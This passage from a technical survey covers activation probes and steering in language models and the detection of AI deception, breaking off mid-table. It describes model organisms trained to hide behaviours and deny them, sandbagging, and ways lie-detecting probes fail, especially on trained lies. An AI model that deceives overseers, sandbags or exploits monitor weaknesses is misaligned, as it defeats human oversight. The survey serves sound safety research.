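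1. Under this assumption, $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$. Suppose instead that $\beta \cdot \delta \le 0$, so that positives score no higher than negatives on average. Replacing every score with its class average can't raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Moving both class averages to the overall average can't raise it either, since this moves the positives up and the negatives down, or leaves them in place. The result is a constant prediction, so $\eta$ was no better than a constant, which contradicts the assumption.
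2. Conversely, any $\beta$ with $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$ beats a constant after suitable rescaling and a suitable choice of $\alpha$. The assumption therefore rules out no $\beta$ on the positive side of $\delta$.
3. Adding $a u$ to an activation, where $u$ has length 1 and $a$ is positive, changes the model's score by $a\,\beta \cdot u$. If $u$ points along $\delta$, this is positive for every possible $\beta$. If $u$ points anywhere else, some possible $\beta$ makes it negative.

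The earlier two-dimensional example, with $\delta = (2, 0)$ and the Fisher direction $(1, -0.8)$, illustrates the third step. Suppose the model's weights are $\beta = (1, 2)$. They satisfy the assumption, since $\beta \cdot \delta = 2$, though as a classifier they would have an AUROC of only 0.69. Moving the activations along the difference of means raises the model's score, but moving them along the Fisher direction lowers it, because $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$, even though the Fisher direction is the better detector.

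This guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, which can be arbitrarily small. It is useful when we know nothing else about $\beta$, because if we knew $\beta$, pushing along it would be best. The later layers of a real model are also not linear, so a large push may not behave as the proof describes.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the difference of means classifies well. A push moves every activation by the same amount, so variation within a class doesn't matter, but a classifier has to separate individual texts despite that variation. The difference of means was barely better than chance at classifying truthfulness in Gemma, even though the theorem applies there too. EleutherAI leaves open why the difference of means sometimes detects concepts robustly on new kinds of data.

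### Comparison with arbitrary pushes

A large push to a model's activations in almost any direction can disturb the model, so a steering result is weak evidence without control directions. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predict a model's final answer before it starts to reason. Pushing along the probe's direction towards the opposite answer flipped answers more often than pushing at right angles to it, but the latter also had a noticeable effect. These arbitrary pushes affected larger models less.

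Uncertain answers are especially easy to change by steering. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards saying "I don't know" on trivia questions. Among wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again, the difference of means raised abstention by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1. Among wrong answers that the model kept repeating, the difference of means raised abstention by only 2 to 5 points. In Qwen and Gemma, the best detector steered nearly as well as the difference of means, so a direction that detects a behaviour well can sometimes also drive it.

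*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports that a trained probe can steer the model. Changing the steering along the probe's weights from strongly negative to strongly positive raised the share of correct TruthfulQA answers by 9.1 points, while random and orthogonal directions changed it by less than one point. The measure was crude because it counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones.

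A trained probe's weights can steer a model better than a direction computed from a formula. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study of conflicting instructions, the Fisher discriminant separated the outcomes best on a subset of four conflicts, but adding it had little success in steering the model and caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four logistic regression probes, one for each conflict, controlled which instruction the model followed. Averaging may have cancelled features specific to one conflict, such as the word "JSON".

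In other cases, none of the directions tested has the intended effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven directions for making answers correct, including a probe's weights and a difference of means. All seven changed the output in unintended ways, though the evaluations were small.

### Changing a judgement without changing behaviour

The NIE measures a model's answers about a text, which may differ from its behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio measured both on Llama-3.1-8B. For the NIE, the model answered YES or NO when asked whether a transcript showed the behaviour. The steered model also generated replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated 24 replies per setting on a scale from 1 to 10.

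On real conversations, pushing along the high-stakes difference-of-means direction at twice the standard strength gave an NIE of 1.34, so the model judged ordinary conversations to be high-stakes more confidently than it judged real high-stakes ones. But the rating of its own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On Roleplaying, pushing along the deception direction at the same strength gave an NIE of 0.35, while the ratings changed by at most 1.3 points. The two measures clearly moved together only on high-stakes requests like those in training, where ratings rose from 4.08 to 7.54.

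On sycophancy, the two measures moved in opposite directions. At the standard strength, the difference of means gave an NIE of −0.92 on arithmetic, so the model became less inclined to call a transcript sycophantic, but the sycophancy rating of its own replies rose from about 1 to 9.42. The replies also became much less coherent, and nobody has checked the ratings against human judgements, so the increase may partly reflect garbled text.

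For deception and high-stakes requests, the difference of means had a larger NIE than logistic regression, as in earlier studies. For sycophancy, the attention probe's direction did best. The other two directions may have done worse because they came from averages over whole replies that differed only in the final answer. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the last-token difference of means, which was their best sycophancy detector.

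For high-stakes requests and sycophancy, steering worked best at layers 6 to 10, about ten layers before the best layers for detection. A probe at layer 20 may therefore detect the result of a computation that steering can change only at an earlier layer.

The texts used to compute a direction can determine whether it changes how a model describes itself or how it behaves. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares nine ways of computing a risk-taking direction in four models. Directions computed from descriptions of a risk-taking character changed how the models described themselves on questionnaires, but left their choices in two tasks at chance. Directions computed from the models' own choices did the reverse. Adding one direction of each kind, with opposite signs, usually made a model report one attitude to risk and act on the other.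 A classifier built from descriptions of a behaviour may therefore detect how a model describes itself and miss what it is about to do.

### Perfect detection without control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe distinguished 50 such questions from 50 about real things with an AUROC of 1.000.

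To find a direction that makes the model refuse, they then took the output weights (the matrix that turns the final activation into token probabilities) and subtracted the average weights for words such as "The" and "Yes" from those for words such as "No" and "cannot". The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of −0.06 with the difference of means between invented and real things. A second detection direction, built from the weights for words such as "Unfortunately", had a similarity of 0.12. Adding the difference of means made the model fabricate more, and removing the second direction from the final activation left the predicted next word essentially unchanged. That activation mostly serves to repeat the name in the question, and its part outside the detection direction is typically about 12 times larger than its part along it.

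The backwards result shows a limit of Belrose's theorem. If the model's refusals depended on a linear score that also predicted which things are invented, a small push along the difference of means would have made it refuse more. Either the refusals don't depend on such a score, or the push was too large for the model's response to stay linear.

Galeone and colleagues also found one direction that both detected a behaviour and drove it. Gemma normally puts JSON data inside code fences, which are lines of backticks. Subtracting the output weights for the backticks from those for an opening brace gave a direction that distinguished fenced from unfenced answers and removed the fences from every answer. None of 100 random directions removed them. But this is an easy case, because the direction directly raises the probability of the token that defines the behaviour.

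The angle between two directions can't replace a steering experiment. In four models, the cosine between the word-based detection and refusal directions was between 0.12 and 0.20, and one of those models refused every question about an invented thing. Even for code fences, a detector computed from activations was nearly at right angles to the direction that removed the fences.

### Removing the truth directions

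Adding a direction tests whether it can produce a behaviour. Removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. One way to do this is to subtract the part of each activation that lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

The score $w \cdot x'$ is then zero for every text, so the direction no longer carries any information.

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (November 2026), Ghosh tested truth directions by removing them. When models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) played a European scholar living in 1500, they labelled as true 41–89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without the role. The truth probes' scores for these falsehoods also shifted towards "true". The scores alone might suggest that the role changed the answers by changing what the models represent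 as true.

Removing the truth directions reduced the effect of the role by only 0–13%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Most of the role's influence must therefore have reached the answer in some other way.

The probes may still have detected a real representation of truth, because a model can hold the same information along several directions or in a non-linear form. Removing a linear component can therefore leave information that the model still uses. Ghosh is fairly confident that the role shifts both probes and answers, but less certain about the mechanism.

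### What a causal test can certify

A probe's weights are used to read a behaviour from activations, so a fairer test of whether the probe has found what drives the behaviour is to steer along the corresponding pattern, $\Sigma_x w$. For the Fisher discriminant, this pattern is the difference of means, $\delta$. Successful steering along $\delta$ therefore supports the Fisher discriminant and the difference-of-means classifier equally, and can't help a user choose between them. Correcting for covariance can still make a classifier far more accurate, as it did for truthfulness in Gemma.

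Such an experiment can show that the average difference between the two classes includes something that influences the output at that layer. This makes it less likely that the classifier depends entirely on features of the training texts that don't affect the model's output. The evidence is much stronger if random directions with the same side effect influence the output less, and if the researchers measure the behaviour itself as well as the model's judgement of a transcript. But the direction may still represent something correlated with the label, as the directions from likely and unlikely text did. The experiment also doesn't measure the classifier's false-positive rate.

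A failed steering test is weaker evidence against using a direction as a classifier than against the claim that it drives the behaviour. Suppose a probe reads the last token of a finished reply, where the model represents that the reply is false. Steering at that token cannot change the words before it, but the probe could still flag every such reply. A monitor works if the signal accompanies the behaviour wherever the monitor is used, and only tests on new kinds of data can show whether it does.

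## Why does accuracy fall on new kinds of data?

A probe's direction stays fixed when the data change, but the activations it has to separate do not. On the new data, let $\delta'$ be the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma'$ the within-class covariance. For normally distributed activations, the earlier formula for the AUROC of a direction $w$ becomes

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta'}{\sqrt{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma' w}}\right).$$

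Accuracy can fall for four reasons:

1. Part of $w$ may point along a feature that tracks the label only in the training data, such as a style of phrasing. On the new data, this part adds noise to the scores but nothing to $w \cdot \delta'$.
2. The correlation between two features may change. If truth and text probability rise together in training but move in opposite directions later, $w \cdot \delta'$ can even become negative.
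3. The model may represent the behaviour differently in the new setting, so that $\delta'$ points elsewhere.
4. A new format, length or language may shift the activations. If both classes shift equally, the ranking survives but the old threshold no longer works.

Real changes in the data usually combine several of these, and the drop in accuracy alone doesn't reveal which one is responsible.

### Probes that detect wording

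Probes for harmful requests can rely on a feature that works only on data like their training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear support vector machines and similar classifiers on the last token's activation in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples were instructions from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from one of two collections of dangerous questions. Accuracy on held-out texts from the same collections was at least 98.8%. On two new collections of harmful requests, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the requests.

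A threshold that is too high can't fully explain such figures, because some probes also ranked the inputs badly. Wang and colleagues also tested a new collection of harmless instructions, and some probes flagged more of these than of the harmful requests. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10% of the harmless instructions and none of the harmful requests in one collection. No threshold would give that result if the probe ranked the harmful requests above the harmless instructions.

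To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of each harmful request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

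Probes seem more likely to learn superficial patterns because of their training data than because, as Wang and colleagues conclude, doing so is inherent to probing. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time on the same kind of data. Smith and colleagues removed formatting differences between their classes before training and got nearly perfect results on new jailbreaks. The models also contain the relevant knowledge, since three of them were right at least 96.5% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a request was harmful.

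### Negation and likely text

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier, a small neural network, on LLaMA-30B. After training on six other sets of statements, it classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. They then negated some of these statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated statements fell to between 37% and 41%.

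A classifier guessing at random would get about half of the statements right, so one that gets 37% right is probably using a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The association between "earth" and "sun" could be such a feature, because it stays strong when the word "doesn't" makes the statement false.

Levinstein and Herrmann next added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, and they concluded that the classifier had probably not found a representation of truth. However, negated statements made up only about 3% of the new training data. Suppose a feature has a gap of $g$ between true and false statements when they are plain, and $-g$ when they are negated. If a share $q$ of the statements are negated and truth is balanced in both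 groups, the gap in the mixture is

$$(1-q)\,g - q\,g = (1-2q)\,g.$$

An even mixture removes the original gap entirely, but a 3% mixture leaves 94% of it, so the feature still predicts the training labels very well.

This is why Marks and Tegmark trained on statements together with their opposites. Adding negated city statements helped mainly on one test set, which consisted of negated statements about Spanish words. Combining "larger than" with "smaller than" statements also improved accuracy, and since these contain no "not", that gain is better evidence that training on opposites helps. *Truth Is Universal* later introduced a classifier designed to avoid the negation failures. It separates simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

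Marks and Tegmark also used their probes trained on likely and unlikely text to test whether the truth probes merely detected text probability. The 10,000 training passages were not factual statements, so these probes could learn about probability but not truth. They still classified statements about Spanish words accurately, because truth and text probability are closely correlated in those statements. When the statements are negated, the correlation is −0.89, and the probes did worse than chance on datasets with such negative correlations.

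A probe that detects only how probable the text is therefore can't classify both plain and negated statements correctly. A truth probe that does well on both must use some other feature, but that feature may not be truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list alternatives such as "true and easily verified online" and "commonly believed", and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from these alternatives with their simple statements.

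Methods that don't use labels can also fail on negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained contrast-consistent search on statements paired with their negations, accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers they report, the classifier gave plain statements an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04, so it had learned to detect negation. These classifiers had a hidden layer. It is much harder for a linear probe to learn to detect negation in this way, because subtracting each group's average activation gives plain and negated statements the same average score before the logistic function.

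The correlation between two features that are both unrelated to the label can also change, as in the earlier example where the Fisher direction's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.80. This effect is hard to isolate in a language model because new data that change such correlations usually also differ in wording and format.

### When the model represents the behaviour differently

A probe trained on plain statements can't transfer to negated ones if the model has no representation of truth that covers both. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the lack of such a representation explains many of the negation failures. For each of six topics, they trained four types of classifier on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions, using eight Llama models. Transfer failed on all six topics in the two versions of Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B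 and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success, so the threshold was low. But the statements were the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models' activations.

Deception may vary in a similar way. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have some truth directions that work across domains and others that work in only one. It also finds that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes sycophantic lying less similar to other kinds of falsehood. A probe trained without examples of sycophantic lies could therefore miss them in the finished assistant. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, reports that activation-based detectors also do much worse on lies that developers instil by training.

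### Missing information or a poor direction?

A deception probe may fail on a new dataset because the activations lack the information needed to detect deception, or because the probe uses the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these causes in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a logistic regression probe on 59 honest and 172 deceptive replies from the Roleplaying dataset, using layer-15 activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged over each reply.

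They tested the probe on three other datasets. In Insider Trading Report, the model plays a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden this and has to confirm that it had not used inside information. In Sandbagging, it is told to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

They also computed the first 100 principal components of the Roleplaying activations. They then trained new probes on labelled data from each target dataset, using only these components as inputs, with five-fold cross-validation.

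| | Insider Trading Report | Insider Trading Confirm | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, trained on Roleplaying | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| AUROC, trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |
| Implied correlation between their scores | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

The 100 components therefore contain enough information to separate the classes in every dataset. The Roleplaying probe did worse because its direction was wrong for the new data.

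The last row of the table follows from the formula for AUROC. The best linear direction on the new data is $w^* = \Sigma'^{-1}\delta'$. Substituting $\delta' = \Sigma' w^*$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}) = r\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}^*),$$

where $\mathrm{AUROC}^*$ is the value for $w^*$ and $r$ is the within-class correlation between the scores on $w$ and $w^*$. If information is missing, $\mathrm{AUROC}^*$ is low. If the direction is poor, $r$ is low. The table treats the target-trained probes as the best possible ones, so its correlations are only estimates. A related measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, predicts how well truth probes transfer with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95, according to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*.

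Yoo and Skapars then looked for a better direction whose weights were still fitted only to Roleplaying labels. They started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the target data. With about 15 components, AUROC on unseen examples rose to 0.929 for Insider Trading Report and 0.832 for Sandbagging. Because weights fitted to role-play worked for all of these kinds of deception, the model is unlikely to represent them entirely separately. But the search needs target labels to choose the components, so it gives an upper limit rather than a usable method.

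Simpler ways of choosing components did badly. Choosing the components with the most variance matched the search only on Insider Trading Confirm, which was already easy. Choosing those that the Roleplaying probe weighted most heavily did about as well as using the full activations. Choosing those that a probe trained on the target dataset weighted most heavily gave a result below chance on Sandbagging, possibly because a component can separate the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions, which gives the Roleplaying weights the wrong sign.

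GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was able to choose some useful components without any target data. For each component, it read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring examples, described the contrast, and rated how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. A probe using the 19 components with the highest rating reached 0.881 on Insider Trading Report and 0.662 on Sandbagging, which closes 78% and 25% of the gap to the search. One component that the original probe relied on mostly reflected an explicit "No". One of the components that transferred contrasted deflecting a question with giving details.

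The experiment covers one model and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not compare the target-trained probes with a text-only classifier. The high AUROCs show that the activations contain information about the label, but honest and deceptive replies differ in content, so some of that information could be about wording.

### A different format around the same content

The text around a task can change a direction even if the task stays the same. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied difference-of-means directions for whether a model is being tested. Noël placed identical tasks inside six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, and each of the 36 pairs of framings gave one direction per model. Two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs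 averaged 0.37.

The choice of framing also affected the scores on a fixed set of 400 prompts. For four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 across the 36 pairs of framings. A researcher who tried only one pair could therefore conclude either that larger models are more aware of tests or that they are less aware. Adding more tasks hardly helps, and Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models would need at least nine pairs of framings.

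Changes in text length or language can also lower accuracy. For example, the "living room" feature did not respond to French. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, AUROC dropped most on the two datasets whose format differed from that of the training data, though those datasets also differed in other ways.

A shift that is the same for every text is the easiest to repair, because only the threshold is wrong. One can estimate the shift from unlabelled texts in the new format and adjust the threshold, if the share of positives is similar in the old and new formats. If AUROC has fallen too, a new threshold won't restore the lost accuracy.

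### Checks before trusting a probe

A flexible classifier can memorise its training data instead of using what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how easily this happens. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Their measure, selectivity, is a probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

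| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer was much better at memorising. Low accuracy on a control task is evidence that a probe's success doesn't come from memorisation. The probe could still be relying on a misleading feature in the data, because random labels also break the link between that feature and the labels. As a different control, Bao and colleagues gave the model random weights. On statements about animals, the AUROC of their four classifiers fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the classifiers depended on what the model had learned.

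For a difference of means, Noël randomises the sign of each pair's difference before averaging:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = \pm 1 \text{ at random}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two activations in pair $i$. The resulting direction has no consistent meaning, but on four models it reached 70% to 116% of previously published scores for test awareness. Each score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so even a meaningless direction can score well by chance at one of the layers. This control helps researchers avoid mistaking such a chance result for a signal.

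A text-only baseline tests whether wording alone could explain a probe's accuracy. On the 400 prompts in Noël's study, a classifier using 725 word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choice" and "would". A high probe score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model represents whether it is being tested. The probe may still use different information from the word-count classifier, since two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons.

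Texts whose wording points to the wrong answer are more informative. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that classify which capabilities a request needs. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B were right about the property in question 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short phrases or sentence embeddings. This result rules out the surface cues that those baselines can use, but not every surface cue.

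Near-miss negatives rule out a specific shortcut. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy training data, they are the 29% of candid replies that agree with a user who is right. If $A_c$ is a probe's AUROC for sycophantic replies against corrections, and $A_s$ its AUROC against sincere agreements, the overall AUROC is

$$0.71\,A_c + 0.29\,A_s.$$

Since $A_c$ can't exceed 1, the overall accuracy gives a minimum for $A_s$. The paper's best probe scored 0.976 on familiar data, so $A_s$ was at least 0.92 and the probe must have detected more than agreement. On arithmetic it scored 0.879, so $A_s$ could have been as low as 0.58 if the share of sincere agreements was the same. Reporting $A_s$ separately would show whether the probe also detected more than agreement on arithmetic.

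Leaving a whole dataset out of training tests whether a probe relies on cues specific to one source. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* trained probes on each of three deception datasets and tested them on the other two, in five models. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out data from the same dataset but 0.468 across datasets. Eleven of the 30 cross-dataset values were below 0.5, and those eleven must have averaged 0.41 or less to produce that mean. Some probes therefore tended to rank honest texts above deceptive ones.

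This check misses any cue that all the datasets share. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses five wordings for honest and deceptive instructions. Four contain opposed terms, such as "correct" and "wrong", while the fifth avoids them. At layer 16, a probe trained on the fifth wording had an AUROC of at least 0.93 on three of the others and 0.32 on the remaining one. Probes trained on the other four reached only 0.45 to 0.69 on the fifth. Leaving out one of the four wordings with opposed terms would not reveal this weakness, because the three left in training contain similar cues.

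### Is the difference of means more robust?

Neither the difference of means nor logistic regression is generally better at resisting misleading features. In the earlier role-play example, a noisy cue did more harm to the difference of means, while a very reliable cue did more harm to the Fisher discriminant. Wang and colleagues found that support vector machines, logistic regression and a small neural network each classified only about 23% to 30% of the harmless look-alikes correctly. They did not test the difference of means, but Noël's directions, which were differences of means, depended heavily on wording.

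The theoretical argument for the difference of means is strongest when correlations between features unrelated to the label change in new data, because the method doesn't use those correlations. Its better results on clinical notes are consistent with this. The advantage disappears if a feature's relation to the label reverses, as with text probability.

The choice of method seems to matter little when the model represents the behaviour differently in the new data. In Bao and colleagues' tests on negated statements, the difference of means, logistic regression, support vector machines and a neural network performed almost equally from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Yoo and Skapars used only logistic regression in the Roleplaying experiment, so it can't be used to compare methods.

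A new format is especially risky for methods that correct for covariance, because they can give a large weight to a coordinate that hardly varied in training. The earlier directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 10)$ both had an AUROC of 0.92 when the third coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.01. If a new format raises that standard deviation to 0.5, the second direction's AUROC falls to 0.61 while the first stays at 0.92. A stronger penalty limits such weights. Logistic regression with averaged tokens still beat the difference of means on Roleplaying and on real high-stakes conversations, so this risk alone is not a reason to prefer the difference of means whenever the format changes.

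## Can these classifiers tell when a model is lying?

When a model is prompted to lie, linear probes usually score its lies well above its honest answers. When the lie comes from training, or uses the same words as an honest answer, results range from below chance to nearly perfect. Both the probes and the methods for deciding which statements are lies vary across these results.

### Apollo's probe and its threshold

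In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on instructed pairs and tested it on replies where the model had a reason to deceive, such as when it played a trader hiding its use of inside information. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in settings such as insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The main result was a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate.

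Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce that recall only by copying an error in the released code. The code pooled the tokens from all the ordinary replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded. With the threshold set on whole replies instead, recall on the Roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Recall can fall only if the threshold rises, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. This is surprising, because single tokens vary more than averages and should give a higher threshold. Short replies are one possible reason. Suppose 98 of 100 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, with independent scores from a standard normal distribution, and the other two have five tokens each and average about 3. The short replies contribute only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, so the threshold from pooled tokens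 is about 2.3, and both short replies exceed it. Flagging only one reply in 100 requires a threshold of about 3.

The correction doesn't change the AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that recall was unstable and could change considerably with a small adjustment, such as reading a different layer.

### Does the model believe otherwise?

In Apollo's tests, the context prompts the model to lie. Developers would also like to catch a model that has acquired a hidden goal in training and denies having it. Researchers have no confirmed natural examples, so they test detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. But like the model trained to claim that the sky is green, a model organism may not believe that what it says is false. In that case its statement has been mislabelled as a lie, and a probe would be right not to flag it.

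Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For some, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. In one family, a model trained to assume that its user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time in new situations.

Asking the model directly is also unreliable. Llama-3.3-70B, the base for many of these model organisms, falsely confessed to 4 of 22 hidden goals and behaviours before anyone had trained it to have them. When asked about four specific hidden behaviours, it falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

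Cooney and colleagues therefore built new organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They did it in five steps:

1. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, such as assuming that the user is a woman but denying any knowledge of the user's gender.
2. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote about 2,000 questions, some that should trigger the behaviour and some that should not.
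3. The Qwen model answered them with the system prompt in place.
4. GPT-5.5 made small edits so that the reasoning and answers fitted the description better.
5. They removed the system prompt and trained the model on the edited transcripts.

The 13 model organisms had seven hidden behaviours between them. Some invented citations, promoted themselves or gave wrong answers to maths questions in English. Cooney and colleagues counted a denial as a lie only if the model's reasoning beforehand showed that it believed what it then denied, for example by stating that the user is female and that the answer should hide this.

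The model had learned to write such reasoning in training, so the reasoning could still be imitation. The gender and maths organisms were therefore tested on new tasks that needed the belief but didn't ask about it. One task was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. The other four behaviours had no such test, so the written reasoning is the only evidence for those beliefs.

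This procedure is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it claims is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can detect. The test would exclude a model that hid its belief even in its reasoning, although that model might be the most important to catch.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

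For prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again under one of 64 honest or 64 lie-inducing system prompts. They tested four detectors:

- Apollo's probe, with the corrected threshold.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which asks the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer. Its training examples include models that confess and models that maintain the lie.
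- A classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes–no questions after the statement and uses the probabilities of the two answers, without reading activations.
- A second language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript, including the reasoning.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Individual models could be far from this trend. On Gemma 4 31B, Apollo's probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.68.

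Accuracy fell sharply on the trained organisms. The table compares medians for prompted lies on the same base models with medians for trained lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

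The two probes ranked trained lies equally well, so the difference in their balanced accuracy comes from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set it to flag 1% of ordinary replies. If it also flagged 1% of honest denials, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that Apollo's probe caught about 5% of the lies, even though its scores contained information that could have identified more of them at a different threshold.

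The language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed what the lying model believed, which favours a judge that reads the reasoning.

The two probes apparently failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 27B the gender prompts instead of training it on them, Apollo's probe was still at chance, with an AUROC of 0.68, so it has trouble with this kind of lie even when a prompt causes the lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the same prompted lies, so training probably caused its drop on the gender organisms.

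### FIBS: more data and larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI got much better results with a larger training set and, in some cases, larger probes. Their dataset, FIBS ("Falsehoods in Broad Settings"), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. In nearly all of them, the truth is either clear from the conversation or common knowledge, so the labels don't depend on which model is being probed. An automated check estimated that about 0.7% of the labels are wrong.

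About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the answer "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is a lie after a false reply and honest after a true one, and the dataset includes both answers after both kinds of reply. A probe therefore can't succeed by detecting the word "Yes" or conversations that contain a false reply.

The same design is useful at test time. Hollinsworth and colleagues often append the question to a new conversation, insert each answer in turn and subtract the two scores. Suppose the activation at answer $a$ in conversation $x$ is the sum of a part $c_x$ from the conversation, a part $u_a$ from the answer, and a part $e_{x,a}$ that depends on the combination. For a linear probe, the difference is

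$$w \cdot (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) + w \cdot (e_{x,\text{yes}} - e_{x,\text{no}}).$$

The first term is the same for every conversation, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The effects of the conversation's topic and style, which usually add noise to a probe's scores, cancel along with $c_x$. The ranking then reflects how well each answer fits the conversation, which should depend on whether the earlier reply was true.

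They compared four probe designs, all reading the same six layers. The last column gives the number of trained weights for a model with 4,096 numbers in each activation.

| Probe | Tokens read | How it works | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Last | One linear probe per layer, with the results averaged | 25,000 |
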